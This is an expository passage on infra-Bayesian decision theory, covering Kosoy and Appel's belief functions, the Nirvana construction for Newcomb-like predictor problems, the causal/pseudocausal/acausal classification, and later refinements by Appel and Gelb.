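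For each policy, a set of environments gives one distribution per environment, plus the mixtures of those distributions. If the bird knows only that Lever 2 gives seeds with a fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5, the worst expected reward for using it twice is 0.3.

A policy-dependent environment also gives one distribution per policy, but the world can differ from one policy to another. When the keeper rewards loyalty to Lever 2, the first try succeeds with probability 0.9 in the set for a loyal bird and 0.1 in the set for a disloyal one. The definition of a belief function doesn't require the two sets to come from the same ordinary environment, so a belief function can represent a world that responds to the policy.

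Belief functions also remove a redundancy in sets of environments. Suppose an agent takes action 0 or 1 and then sees outcome 0 or 1. In one environment the outcome is always 0, and in another it is always 1. Adding a third environment, in which the outcome copies the action, doesn't change the belief function, because the third behaves like the first if the agent takes action 0 and like the second if it takes action 1. This relies on the theory's restriction to deterministic policies. An agent that chose its action by tossing a private coin could distinguish the third environment, because only there would the outcome always match the toss.

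Kosoy and Appel normalise all the sets in a belief function together, with a single shift and a single scaling factor, because rescaling each set separately would make the values of different policies incomparable. Updating works as it does for single sets, and the consistency theorem still holds.

### Writing the prediction into the environment

Kosoy and Appel also wanted to describe predictors using only ordinary environments, which respond to the agent's acts but not to its policy. Their construction relies on Murphy choosing the environment after seeing the policy.

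The construction starts from a policy-dependent environment μ(o | h, a, π). For each deterministic policy π′, it fixes the last argument at π′, which gives an ordinary environment that behaves as though the agent followed π′, whatever the agent actually does. Here π′ serves as the environment's prediction. The construction then modifies each environment so that if the agent takes an action other than the one π′ prescribes, the next observation is Nirvana, an imaginary outcome of maximal reward. The agent has Knightian uncertainty over the resulting environments.

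In Newcomb's problem there are two policies and so two environments. Without the Nirvana rule, the payoffs are as follows.

| Agent's policy | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both boxes | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy always picks the prediction that the agent will take both boxes, because that prediction leaves the opaque box empty. The agent then does better by taking both boxes, as a causal decision theorist would. The Nirvana rule replaces the two entries where the prediction is false.

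| Agent's policy | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both boxes | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy now avoids the false predictions because they would give the agent the highest possible reward. That leaves one entry in each row, and the agent takes one box. The remaining entries match the values we get by treating the policy-dependent environment directly as a belief function, where the box is full if the agent's policy is to take one box and empty if it is to take both.

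The collection must include every policy the agent could follow. If it contained only the prediction of two boxes, taking one box would lead to Nirvana for certain, and the agent would take one box to get a reward that doesn't exist. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that, for every policy, Murphy has at least one option with no chance of Nirvana.

The same requirement explains why infinite Nirvana doesn't work with randomised policies. An agent that took one box with probability ½ would contradict either prediction half the time, so both environments would have infinite value for it. Adding randomised predictions would not help, because a single act cannot contradict a prediction that gives both acts some probability. Murphy could then choose a prediction that made one-boxing very unlikely, and the agent could never prove it wrong.

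The agent goes to Nirvana when it departs from the policy written into the environment, not when the predictor makes a mistake. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. The opaque box is then full with probability 0.99 in the environment for one-boxers and 0.01 in the environment for two-boxers. A one-boxer who finds the box empty does not go to Nirvana, because the predictor was wrong but the agent still followed the written policy. Murphy still has to match the written policy to the agent's real one, so one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as in the evidential calculation.

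*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, a newer treatment, replaces Nirvana with a contradiction.

That treatment works with losses and with contributions, which are measures whose total mass may be less than 1. The missing mass is the probability of a contradiction. The loss is 0 for leaving with $1,000,000 and 1 for leaving with $1,000. A history in which the agent acts against the prediction has zero mass, so it adds nothing to the expected loss. Murphy chooses the prediction that gives the highest expected loss, so a two-boxer faces the correct prediction and has a loss of 1. A one-boxer has a loss of 0 whichever prediction Murphy chooses. The $1,001,000 outcome doesn't need a loss because it never occurs.

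An optimist can handle perfect predictors too, as Kosoy agreed, if false predictions bring infinite punishment instead of Nirvana. The best entry in the first row is then $1,000,000 and the best in the second is $1,000. The reward or punishment has to suit the rule, because a pessimist who expected punishment would value both policies at minus infinity, and an optimist who expected Nirvana would value both at plus infinity. Hurwicz's compromise between the worst and best cases also fails, because giving any weight to an infinite best case makes every score infinite.

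These problems don't arise if the agent uses the belief function directly. Each policy's set then contains one distribution, so its worst and best values are equal, and every rule selects one box. The solution to Newcomb's problem therefore doesn't depend on pessimism.

### How much Nirvana has to be worth

Kosoy and Appel consider two versions of Nirvana. One gives infinite reward, and the other gives a reward of 1, the ordinary maximum, at every later step. The finite version is enough for Newcomb's problem because a false prediction there leads to Nirvana immediately and with certainty. It can fail when the agent is unlikely to get a chance to contradict the prediction, or has to wait a long time for one.

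Suppose a bird can stay in an aviary or leave it for a reward of 0.3. A storm comes with probability q. The keeper puts out plenty of seed, worth 0.9, if the bird would stay quiet in a storm, and little seed, worth 0.1, if it would screech. Nirvana brings the total reward to 1. The last column gives the worst value when q is 0.01.

| Bird's policy | Prediction: quiet | Prediction: screech | Prediction: leave | Worst |
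|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and be quiet | 0.9 | 0.1 + 0.9q | 1 | 0.109 |
| Stay and screech | 0.9 + 0.1q | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Leave | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A quiet bird would actually receive 0.9. But Murphy can falsely predict that it would screech, because only a storm would expose the error. The 1% chance of Nirvana is too small to make up for the missing seed, so the bird leaves. It makes the right choice only if q is above 2/9, or about 22%, and it values that choice correctly only if q is at least 8/9. If Nirvana's reward is infinite, any positive q is enough.

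Distance in time has a similar effect. Suppose the storm is certain but t days away, and the rewards in the table are daily. Let γ be the agent's discount factor, so that a reward counts γ times as much for each day of delay. The days from t onwards carry γ^t of the total weight, so γ^t replaces q in the table. With γ = 0.99, the bird undervalues being quiet if the storm is 12 or more days away, and it leaves if the storm is 150 or more days away.

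In general, let v be the average reward under a correct prediction and w the lower average under a false one, leaving Nirvana aside. If the agent has a probability q of contradicting the false prediction at step t, Murphy has no reason to choose that prediction when

q × γ^t ≥ (v − w) / (1 − w).

A designer can make this condition easier to meet by shrinking ordinary rewards relative to Nirvana. Dividing every reward in the example by ten while keeping Nirvana at 1 lowers the right-hand side from 0.89 to 0.08. Infinite Nirvana is the limit of this process.

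Repetition also helps a patient agent. If a storm comes each night with probability 0.01 and γ is 0.9999, a quiet bird that the keeper keeps misjudging can expect to reach Nirvana early in its long future. False predictions are then worth about 0.99 to the bird, more than the 0.9 from correct ones, so Murphy predicts correctly. This fits Kosoy and Appel's view that the finite version is closer to learning theory, which studies patient agents in repeated situations. Appel has pointed out that a difficulty remains, because the false predictions might concern events that move further into the future faster than the agent's patience grows.

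The infinite version can represent more problems but complicates the mathematics. An update adds the value of the excluded branches to the offset. Any chance of Nirvana in those branches would make the offset infinite, so Kosoy and Appel have to discard such a-measures before updating. Infinite rewards also cause problems with a prior over hypotheses, because a policy has infinite value if even one hypothesis, however improbable, mistakenly gives Murphy no way to keep that policy out of Nirvana. With finite Nirvana, a hypothesis with prior probability 0.01 can add at most 0.01 to a policy's value.

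### Where Nirvana comes from

Appel found that Nirvana, an imaginary reward, arises automatically in a translation between two kinds of hypothesis. It can look like a hack added to produce the desired answer, and Appel once thought of it that way.

A third-person hypothesis describes the history of the world from outside, with the agent's acts as facts like any others. A first-person hypothesis, such as a belief function, takes the agent's policy as an input. The agent can turn a third-person hypothesis into a first-person one by updating it, for each policy, on the fact that the agent follows that policy.

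An infra-Bayesian update needs a value for the histories it excludes. After a coin toss, that value is what the agent's plan would have earned had the coin landed the other way. Histories in which the agent follows a different policy must be handled differently, because the agent stops caring about them once it has decided. Appel compared two simple options, giving these histories a value of 0 or 1.

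Counting them as 0 makes Murphy favour the distribution that the evidence counts against, just as keeping weights without offsets does. Appel prefers to count them as 1 because this corrects the fault. Suppose one distribution gave the fact a probability of 0.2 and another gave it 0.8, and the agent receives a fixed reward r if the fact holds. The values are then 0.2r + 0.8 and 0.8r + 0.2, so Murphy picks the second distribution, which fits the evidence better.

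In Newcomb's problem, the third-person hypothesis contains two histories and their mixtures. In the first history, the agent takes one box and finds it full. In the second, it takes both and finds the opaque one empty. On a scale where $1,001,000 is 1, these histories are worth 0.999 and 0.001. When the agent updates on taking one box, the first history keeps its value and the excluded one counts as 1, so the worst value is 0.999. When it updates on taking both, the worst value is 0.001. This reproduces the finite-Nirvana table without adding an imaginary outcome.

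Infinite Nirvana is also the value assigned to a contradiction, and it arises if rewards can be any real numbers. A contradiction removes every possibility from a set, and the lowest value over an empty set is infinite by mathematical convention.

This answers most of the objection. The result still depends on choosing 1 instead of 0, and with 0 both policies in Newcomb's problem would be worth nothing. But Appel justifies the choice by considering which distributions should guide an update, without mentioning predictors. Appel also sees a precedent in modal decision theory, in which agents reason by searching for proofs. If such an agent proves that it won't take an act, it takes the act, because taking it would contradict the proof, and anything follows from a contradiction, including that the act has the best possible result.

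### Comparison with evidential decision theory

Another reader thought the construction was really evidential decision theory, because an evidential agent that gave false predictions zero probability would assign each policy in Newcomb's problem the same value as the infra-Bayesian agent does. The respondent accepted this for Newcomb's problem, and *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* notes that both theories recommend one box. Aryal and colleagues report that their infra-Bayesian agent finds the best strategy in this problem, but an evidential agent would too, so this result cannot distinguish the two theories.

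They differ in how they handle an agent's beliefs about its own acts. In the cosmic ray problem, an agent can go left for a reward of 0.4 or right for a reward of 0.5. In rare cases, a cosmic ray flips its decision and damages it, leaving it with a reward of 0. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure it will go left, and believes that if it goes right, a cosmic ray almost certainly caused it to. An evidential agent concludes that going right is worth about 0, so it goes left and never tests that estimate.

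An infra-Bayesian agent's choice depends on how its third-person hypothesis describes its own acts. Appel worked through three versions, counting excluded histories as 1.

| Distributions in the hypothesis | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|
| One: left with probability 0.999, otherwise right because of a ray | 0.4006 | 0.999 |
| Two: certainly left without a ray, or certainly right because of a ray | 0.4 | 0 |
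| Two: the agent decides on left or on right, and a ray flips either decision with probability 0.001 | 0.4006 | 0.5005 |

The third version describes the problem as intended, and the agent correctly goes right. In the second, going right does come with cosmic rays, so the agent avoids it. In the first, the agent goes right for a bad reason. Under its hypothesis, this act almost never happens, so nearly all of the act's value comes from excluded histories that count as 1. An agent that reasoned this way might perform a disastrous act because it was confident that it would not.

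Appel proposes that the third-person hypothesis should have Knightian uncertainty about the agent's policy instead of giving it a single probability. For each policy, the hypothesis should include at least one distribution under which the agent probably follows that policy. Murphy can then use that distribution to show what the policy leads to. An evidential agent could also escape the trap if it started with more even probabilities for what it would do, but its advice would still depend on those probabilities.

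After updating, an evidential agent judges its options by what can still happen, while an infra-Bayesian agent also counts the value of the branches that did not occur, so it pays in counterfactual mugging.

### Which predictors a belief function can represent

Kosoy and Appel prove a general result that they call maximin UDT, after updateless decision theory. Let S be a set of policy-dependent environments that meets a continuity condition described below. For each policy π, put into Θ(π) the distributions over histories that π produces in the environments in S, all with offset 0. After the usual completion and normalisation, Θ is a valid belief function, and for every utility function U,

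argmax_π inf_{e ∈ S} E_{π·e}[U] = argmax_π E_{Θ(π)}[U].

Here π·e is the distribution over histories when policy π interacts with environment e. The left side contains the policies with the best worst-case performance across the environments in S, and the right side contains those an infra-Bayesian agent selects. If S contains one environment, these are exactly the policies that updateless decision theory recommends.

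With more than one environment, Murphy can choose a different one for each policy. Suppose the agent knows only that Newcomb's predictor is right with a probability between 0.4 and 0.99, whichever policy the agent follows. The worst case for taking one box is an accuracy of 0.4, which gives an expected $400,000. The worst case for taking both is an accuracy of 0.99, which gives an expected $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box, although it would expect $601,000 from taking both if the accuracy were 0.4.

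The theorem also covers predictors that the agent would like to escape. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death waits in whichever of two cities he predicts the agent will choose. Suppose survival is worth 1 and the agent can buy the use of a coin that Death cannot predict for 0.1. Choosing either city outright is worth 0, while buying the coin is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the agent buys it. Buying the coin is a deterministic act, and the coin belongs to the environment. A causal decision theorist with a fixed probability for Death's location always thinks one of the cities offers at least an even chance of survival, and so never buys the coin.

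The continuity condition limits how much the present can depend on what the agent would do in the distant future. For any history and any margin ε, there must be a number n such that, in every environment in S, the probabilities of the next observation differ by at most ε between any two policies that agree for the first n steps. A finite set of environments meets the condition if each of its members does.

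In a repeated Newcomb's problem, the condition allows a predictor who fills the box if the agent would take one box in each of the next 100 rounds. A change of policy in round 1,000,000 then affects nothing before about round 999,900. The predictor may even examine the whole policy, provided that distant rounds have little effect on the prediction. For instance, the chance of a full box in the first round could be the sum of 1/2^k over all rounds k in which the agent would take one box. If two policies agree for the first ten rounds, their chances of a full box in the first round differ by at most 1/1,024.

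The condition excludes a predictor who fills the box only if the agent would take one box forever. An agent that would take both boxes just once, a billion rounds from now, finds the first box empty, while an agent that would never do so finds it full. Two such policies can agree for any finite number of rounds, but their first observations differ completely.

Kosoy and Appel need the condition partly to guarantee that a best policy exists. Suppose only the first round pays, and the predictor fills its box with probability 1 − 1/n, where n is the first later round in which the agent would take both boxes. If there is no such round, the box stays empty. The agent can always improve its chances by planning to take both boxes one round later, but if it postpones this forever, it gets nothing. So no policy is best, which cannot happen in a continuous problem.

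The framework also assumes that the agent remembers its whole history. This excludes the absent-minded driver problem, in which a driver must decide whether to turn off at a junction without knowing whether he has already passed an identical one. Kosoy and Appel had not fitted that problem into their theory when they proved the theorem. They also acknowledge that the theorem assumes the agent starts with the correct hypothesis, and they consider it more interesting to ask whether an agent could learn it from a broad prior.

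The theorem applies to belief functions written down directly, and it allows perfect predictors. Rewriting such a belief function as a set of ordinary environments with Nirvana is harder, because a false prediction can sometimes keep the agent out of the situation where it would have proved the prediction wrong. This happens in Newcomb's problem when both boxes are transparent and the predictor never errs.

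## Three kinds of dependence: causal, pseudocausal and acausal

Kosoy and Appel sort belief functions into three classes, according to how the world may depend on the agent's policy. In a causal belief function, the world depends only on the agent's acts. In a pseudocausal one, it can also depend on the policy, except for what the agent would do in situations that have no chance of arising. In an acausal one, it can depend on any part of the policy. A set of ordinary environments with Nirvana can represent any pseudocausal belief function, but not every acausal one.

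Leaving Nirvana aside, every causal belief function is also pseudocausal, and every pseudocausal one is also acausal. But when Kosoy and Appel call a problem acausal, they usually mean that it is not pseudocausal.

### The three conditions

A belief function Θ is causal if every possibility in it comes from an ordinary environment whose responses to all other policies are also possibilities in Θ. Write π·e for the distribution over histories when policy π interacts with environment e. The condition is that for every policy π and every a-measure (m, b) in Θ(π), there are an environment e and a weight λ ≥ 0 such that

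m = λ(π·e), and (λ(π′·e), b) is in Θ(π′) for every policy π′.

Kosoy and Appel prove that a causal belief function Θ is equivalent to a set of environments, each with a weight λ and an offset b. If we collect every environment that fits Θ and let each policy interact with all of them, we get Θ back. If the sets that Θ assigns to policies contain only probability distributions, λ is 1 and b is 0.

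The keeper who sets up Lever 2 overnight breaks this condition. Suppose two birds both start on Lever 2 and move to Lever 1 if they get seeds. After an empty try, the loyal bird stays on Lever 2 and the fickle bird leaves. The first try yields seeds with probability 0.9 for the loyal bird and 0.1 for the fickle one. An ordinary environment must give both birds the same chance of seeds on the first try, because both start on the same lever. But the fickle bird's set contains no distribution with a 0.9 chance of seeds on that try, so the belief function isn't causal.

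Pseudocausality is a weaker condition. It requires that, for all policies π and π′,

if (m, b) is in Θ(π), and π′ could have produced every history to which m gives positive weight, then (m, b) is in Θ(π′).

The two policies then differ only after histories that have probability zero under m, so switching from one to the other should not make m impossible. Kosoy said on AXRP that, under this condition, the agent's choices in a counterfactual of probability zero cannot affect what happens.

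The keeper meets this condition. An empty first try has a positive probability for both birds, and they act differently after it. Neither bird could have produced all of the other's possible histories, so the condition doesn't require their sets to overlap. The world still depends on the policy here. When a reader described pseudocausal problems as ones where the policy has no influence, Appel objected that a kind of non-causal influence remains. The world adjusts to avoid contradictions, and the agent can exploit this by acting so that bad outcomes would involve a contradiction.

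Acausal belief functions need only meet the general requirements for all belief functions, including continuity. A predictor who fills a box only if the agent would take one box forever violates continuity, and so falls outside all three classes.

Pseudocausality also determines whether false predictions can harm the agent. Suppose the environment contains the prediction π, but the agent's policy is π′. If the two policies act differently after some history that can occur, the agent has a chance of contradicting the prediction and reaching Nirvana. If they differ only after histories that cannot occur, the agent behaves exactly as predicted, and Murphy can use the false prediction without risking Nirvana. In a pseudocausal problem this doesn't help Murphy, because whatever happens under the false prediction was already possible under the true one. In other problems, Murphy can use the false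 prediction to give the agent a worse outcome than any correct prediction would.

### Transparent boxes and a perfect predictor

Kosoy and Appel's example of such a problem is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. One box holds $1. A predictor who is never wrong puts $100 in the other box if she predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent sees both boxes before choosing, so its policy must specify what to do if the predictor's box is full and what to do if it is empty. One-boxing means taking only the predictor's box, and two-boxing means taking both.

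| Policy | The only possibility in its set | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | Box full, agent one-boxes | $100 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | Box full, agent one-boxes | $100 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | Box empty, agent one-boxes | $0 |
| Always two-box | Box empty, agent two-boxes | $1 |

An agent that uses this belief function directly has no difficulty. It picks one of the first two policies and receives $100.

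The belief function is not pseudocausal, however. An agent that always two-boxes finds the box empty and two-boxes. An agent that one-boxes if the box is full and two-boxes if it is empty could have produced the same history, but its set doesn't contain that history. An agent that two-boxes if the box is full and one-boxes if it is empty finds the box empty and one-boxes. An agent that always one-boxes could have produced this second history, but its set doesn't contain it either.

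We recover these missing possibilities by rewriting the problem as a set of environments with Nirvana, one for each policy the predictor might expect.

| Agent's policy | Prediction: always one-box | Prediction: one-box if full, two-box if empty | Prediction: two-box if full, one-box if empty | Prediction: always two-box | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $100 | $100 | $0 | Nirvana | $0 |
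| One-box if full, two-box if empty | $100 | $100 | Nirvana | $1 | $1 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | Nirvana | Nirvana | $0 | Nirvana | $0 |
| Always two-box | Nirvana | Nirvana | Nirvana | $1 | $1 |

In the second row, if Murphy chooses the prediction that the agent always two-boxes, the box is empty. The agent two-boxes, as predicted, and gets $1. The prediction is false, because this agent would have one-boxed on seeing a full box, but it never sees one. Making Nirvana's reward infinite doesn't help, because the agent has no chance of reaching it.

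The agent is now indifferent between always two-boxing and two-boxing only if the box is empty. If it chooses to always two-box, it gets $1 in a world where another policy would have earned $100.

Kosoy and Appel classify Newcomb's problem, Death in Damascus, counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail (in which a predictor sends a threatening letter) as pseudocausal even when the predictor is perfect, so perfect prediction alone does not cause this failure. They distinguish two kinds of sacrifice. In the first, the agent is willing to make a bad situation worse so that it never arises. If the prediction is false, the agent ends up in that situation and can prove the predictor wrong by acting as it intended. In the second, the agent is willing to accept less in a good situation so that it can arise. The full box requires the second kind, because the agent must give up $1 to be offered $100.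 A false prediction then keeps the agent out of the only situation in which it could prove the predictor wrong.

The condition also fails in some harmless cases. Suppose the keeper's rule becomes certain, so that the first try on Lever 2 always yields seeds for the loyal bird and never does for the fickle one. After getting seeds, the loyal bird moves to Lever 1, where it has a 0.9 chance of more. The fickle bird would have done the same after seeds, so pseudocausality requires its set to include this possibility. The set doesn't include it, so the condition fails. Adding it would change nothing, because the possibility is worth 0.95 and the fickle bird's true prospects, an empty try and then Lever 1, are worth only 0.45, so Murphy would never choose it.

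Kosoy used the term "effective pseudocausality" on AXRP for problems in which counterfactuals of probability zero can affect the agent in only one direction. Her example was another version of the transparent Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor considers what the agent would do if it saw an empty box. The predictor cannot show an empty box to an agent that would respond by one-boxing, because that would make the prediction wrong.

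Kosoy also suggested that pseudocausality could serve as a fairness condition. A decision theory needs some standard for which problems it should solve, because someone can always invent a problem that defeats a particular kind of agent, such as one where the predictor punishes agents of that kind. But the full-box problem meets the standard that Yudkowsky and Soares apply to Newcomb's problem, since the predictor responds only to what the agent would do, not why. Pseudocausality is stricter because it also requires the predictor to risk being proved wrong. It is hard to see why a problem without that risk should count as unfair when any agent could earn the $100 by adopting the right policy.

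### Three repairs

The simplest fix is to assume that the predictor makes mistakes with some small probability ε. The box is then full with probability 1 − ε for agents who would one-box on seeing it full, and with probability ε for all others. Both a full and an empty box now have positive probability under every policy, so any two different policies lead to different acts with positive probability, which makes the problem pseudocausal.

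If Murphy falsely predicts that the agent always two-boxes, the box is still full with probability ε. When it is full, the agent one-boxes and reaches Nirvana. If Nirvana's reward is infinite, any positive ε makes Murphy predict correctly. For ε = 0.01, one-boxing if full and two-boxing if empty is worth 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $1 = $99.01. Always two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $101 = $2.

Another repair keeps the predictor perfect and adds randomness to the agent's acts instead. The agent forms an intention, but a coin occasionally makes it do the opposite. The predictor predicts the intention and knows how the coin will land, so she works out which act to expect and fills or empties the box accordingly. The agent goes to Nirvana if its intention, rather than its final act, contradicts the predicted intention.

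Suppose the agent intends to one-box if the box is full and two-box if it is empty, but Murphy predicts that it always intends to two-box. Usually the box is empty, and the agent's intention matches the prediction. But when the coin is going to reverse the agent's act, the predictor expects it to one-box and fills the box. The agent sees the full box and intends to one-box, but the coin makes it take both boxes. Its intention contradicts the prediction, so it goes to Nirvana. To prevent this, Murphy must predict correctly. If the coin reverses 1% of acts, any policy of intending to one-box on seeing a full box is worth at least $99, and any other policy is worth at most $1.99.

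Both repairs change the problem. Kosoy and Appel preferred a third repair, which keeps the predictor and the agent perfectly reliable but changes what counts as possible. They found it by considering what happens as ε shrinks to zero.

Suppose the agent knows only that the error rate is positive and at most 1%. If the agent one-boxes when the box is full and two-boxes when it is empty, the false prediction "always two-box" has infinite value for it at every such error rate. But a belief must contain the limits of its members, so it also includes the limit where the error rate is zero. Murphy can choose this limit, where the false prediction is worth $1.

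If we instead remove every possibility that involves Nirvana before taking limits, the false predictions disappear. For this agent, the limit adds only the outcome of a perfect and correct prediction, which is a full box and $100. The resulting belief function covers every error rate from zero to 1%. It still isn't pseudocausal, so it doesn't correspond to a set of ordinary environments.

Kosoy and Appel therefore introduced surmeasures. A surmeasure is a measure together with a label, "possible" or "impossible", for every history that ends in Nirvana. A history with positive weight must be labelled "possible", but a history with zero weight can be too. They write the probability of a possible history with zero weight as 0⁺ and treat it as infinitesimal. Because Nirvana is infinitely good, even a 0⁺ chance of reaching it gives a surmeasure infinite value, so Murphy avoids choosing that surmeasure.

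They also changed the distance between measures to account for these labels. Two surmeasures are close only if their weights are close and the same short histories ending in Nirvana are possible under both. If the shortest such history on which they differ has length t, the distance between them is at least γ^t, where γ is below 1. As the error rate falls to zero, the false prediction now converges to a surmeasure in which the agent finds an empty box with probability 1 and a full one with probability 0⁺, so Nirvana remains possible in the limit. Kosoy and Appel prove that adding all such limits to the ordinary signed a-measures gives exactly the signed a-measures with labels.

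A survironment is an environment that can give observations an infinitesimal probability, written 0⁺, after which Nirvana is guaranteed at some point. With survironments, Murphy has to predict correctly in the full-box problem, and the agent earns $100. This repair works only if Nirvana's reward is infinite, because an infinitesimal chance of a finite reward adds nothing. It also treats a perfect predictor as having an infinitesimal chance of being wrong, which may seem as artificial as the problem it solves. An agent that uses the acausal belief function directly doesn't need the repair.

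### The translation theorems

Kosoy and Appel prove that these ways of representing a problem are interchangeable. The operation N⁻ removes every possibility with any chance of Nirvana, and the operation N⁺ adds Nirvana. To form the new set for a policy π, N⁺ takes each possibility from the set of every policy π′ and has the agent follow π instead. Histories that π could have produced stay the same, and an agent that departs from a history goes to Nirvana. N⁺ then adds all mixtures and limits of the results.

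The pseudocausal translation theorem has two parts:

- If Θ is pseudocausal, then N⁺(Θ) is causal, and N⁻(N⁺(Θ)) = Θ.
- If Θ is causal, then N⁻(Θ) is pseudocausal.

The full-box problem shows why the first part needs pseudocausality. The set for the policy of always two-boxing includes the possibility that the box is empty and the agent two-boxes. The policy of two-boxing only if the box is empty is consistent with this history, so N⁺ puts the possibility in that policy's set too, without any Nirvana. N⁻ then doesn't remove it, so we don't get the original belief function back.

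The acausal translation theorem gives the same result for acausal belief functions and surcausal ones, which are causal belief functions built from survironments. Adding Nirvana now also labels as possible every history in which the agent acts against the prediction, even if the history has zero weight. The false possibility in the full-box problem therefore enters the set with a 0⁺ chance of Nirvana, and removing Nirvana removes that possibility from the set.

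Together, the theorems let one either remove Nirvana and work directly with belief functions that respond to the policy, or add Nirvana so that every hypothesis describes environments that react to acts. The agent does the same thing in both cases. Kosoy and Appel also prove that two hypotheses give every policy the same value under every utility function exactly when they are identical once Nirvana is removed.

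The second option is important for reinforcement learning, where a hypothesis usually specifies what the agent will observe after each action. Kosoy pointed out on AXRP that such a hypothesis cannot directly express that the predictor will predict the agent correctly. The Nirvana rule is used instead, and observations never contradict it because an agent facing a good predictor never sees a prediction fail.

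Kosoy and Appel also use the theorems to mix causal belief functions with infinite Nirvana. Mixing them directly under a prior can produce a result that doesn't meet the conditions for a hypothesis, so they remove Nirvana from each function, mix the resulting pseudocausal belief functions, and then add Nirvana to the mixture. Updating doesn't require these steps because it always produces a belief function of the same class.

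### The revised account

Appel later rebuilt the classification on simpler foundations. The revised version identifies each class by what a complete description of the world must contain.

| Class | What describes the world | How the policy makes a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | The agent's policy and the history that will occur | The world can respond to the policy as it would to any other fact |
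| Pseudocausal | The history that will occur | The agent's acts make some histories contradictory |
| Causal | A complete environment with a response to every act | The environment responds to the agent's acts |

In the first case, the agent recovers a belief function from uncertainty about such descriptions by updating on its own policy. In the second, it updates on the history being one that its policy could produce. In the third, it lets its policy interact with the environment. Appel proved that each kind of description can represent every belief function in its class.

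The revision also changed the definition of pseudocausality. Let E_Θ(π)[f] be the worst expected value of f over Θ(π). For a utility function U with values between 0 and 1, let U_π′ be equal to U on histories that π′ could produce and to 1 on all others. A belief function is pseudocausal in the new sense if, for all π, π′ and U,

E_Θ(π)[U_π′] ≥ E_Θ(π′)[U].

The left side is the value an agent gets by following π′ when the world has predicted π, with a reward of 1 for contradicting the prediction. The condition therefore means that a false prediction is never worse for the agent than a correct one. Replacing 1 with infinity gives roughly the 2020 condition.

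With a reward of 1, the new condition is stricter. The problem of the bird in the aviary is pseudocausal in the 2020 sense because a storm, however unlikely, can always expose a false prediction. But it fails the new condition because a quiet bird that the keeper takes for a screecher has a value of only 0.109, compared with 0.9 under a correct prediction.

Appel also defined a weaker version that measures how far a problem falls short. For belief functions made of probability distributions, x-pseudocausality requires that for every distribution μ in Θ(π) and every policy π′,

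μ(histories that π′ could not produce) ≥ x × d(μ, Θ(π′)).

Here x is a number between 0 and 1, and d is the smallest total variation distance from μ to any member of Θ(π′). The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. A false prediction can therefore change the world a lot only if the agent has a good chance of contradicting it. If a belief function is x-pseudocausal and the agent's utilities are all between 0 and x, with Nirvana worth 1, then allowing false predictions doesn't change the value of any policy.

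In the full-box problem with an error rate of 1%, suppose the predictor wrongly expects an agent to always two-box, when the agent would two-box only if the box is empty. The agent has a 0.01 chance of contradicting the prediction, and the distance is 0.99, so x can be at most 1/99. Nirvana must therefore be worth at least 99 times the largest ordinary payoff, or 99 × $101 = $9,999. Comparing each policy's values under true and false predictions gives the exact requirement of $9,900, so the general condition is only slightly too demanding here. As the error rate approaches zero, the required reward grows without limit.

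Dropping the policy from the description of the world always turns an acausal belief function into a pseudocausal one. The predictor may then make any prediction, though it risks being contradicted. In the full-box problem with a perfect predictor, this change lowers the value of always one-boxing from $100 to $0, and the value of two-boxing only if the box is empty from $100 to $1.

Appel also has a result about models that unfold step by step through hidden states, with Knightian uncertainty about each transition. A sufficiently regular model of this kind yields a pseudocausal belief function after normalisation, even if some transitions are contradictions. If every transition gives a credal set, the belief function is causal. The belief function can be acausal without being pseudocausal only if the agent also updates the initial state on its own policy.

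This also simplifies the translation between classes. In a pseudocausal model, an act that doesn't match the history leads to a contradiction. Replacing the contradiction with an ordinary state of maximal reward makes the model causal, and the elaborate 2020 translation reduces to this substitution.

### A definition for finite problems

In 2025, Gelb gave a simpler definition for problems that end after a fixed number of steps and give each policy a single distribution over histories. Let ν_π be the distribution for policy π. Such a problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* with the following property:

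if π* could have produced every history that has positive probability under ν_π, then π is also optimal.

In other words, an agent that follows a suboptimal policy always has some chance of doing something that an agent following π* would not.

The full-box problem also fails this test, because neither of its two optimal policies has the required property. One optimal policy is to always one-box. It could have produced the history in which the agent finds an empty box and one-boxes, which is what happens to an agent that one-boxes only if the box is empty. The other is to two-box only if the box is empty. It could have produced the history in which the agent finds an empty box and two-boxes, which is what happens to an agent that always two-boxes.

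For problems of this kind, the 2020 condition implies Gelb's. If π* could have produced everything that happens under π, the 2020 condition requires ν_π to be in the set for π*. That set contains only one distribution, so the two policies have the same distribution and π is optimal too.

The reverse implication fails. Gelb's definition compares suboptimal policies with a single optimal one and depends on the losses, whereas the 2020 condition compares all pairs of policies regardless of the losses. For example, when the keeper's rule is certain, the best policy is the loyal bird's, which is worth 0.95. A fickle bird gets an empty try and then leaves Lever 2, which the loyal bird would never do. Every other suboptimal policy also leads to an act that the loyal bird would not perform. The problem is therefore pseudocausal by Gelb's definition but not by the 2020 one.

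Gelb's version, which is also the condition in Gelb's theorem about repeated play, is better for judging whether an agent will find the best policy, because it ignores violations that do no harm. The 2020 version is better for describing the world, because whether a belief function meets it doesn't depend on the agent's goals.

### Statistics or logical structure

After interviewing Kosoy, Filan criticised the theory for handling only pseudocausal environments. He argued that it describes an environment's statistics and not its internal workings, which makes it more statistical than a reader of Yudkowsky and Soares might hope. He guessed that progress on transparent Newcomb's problem would require adding the right kind of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about facts that follow from what the agent already knows.

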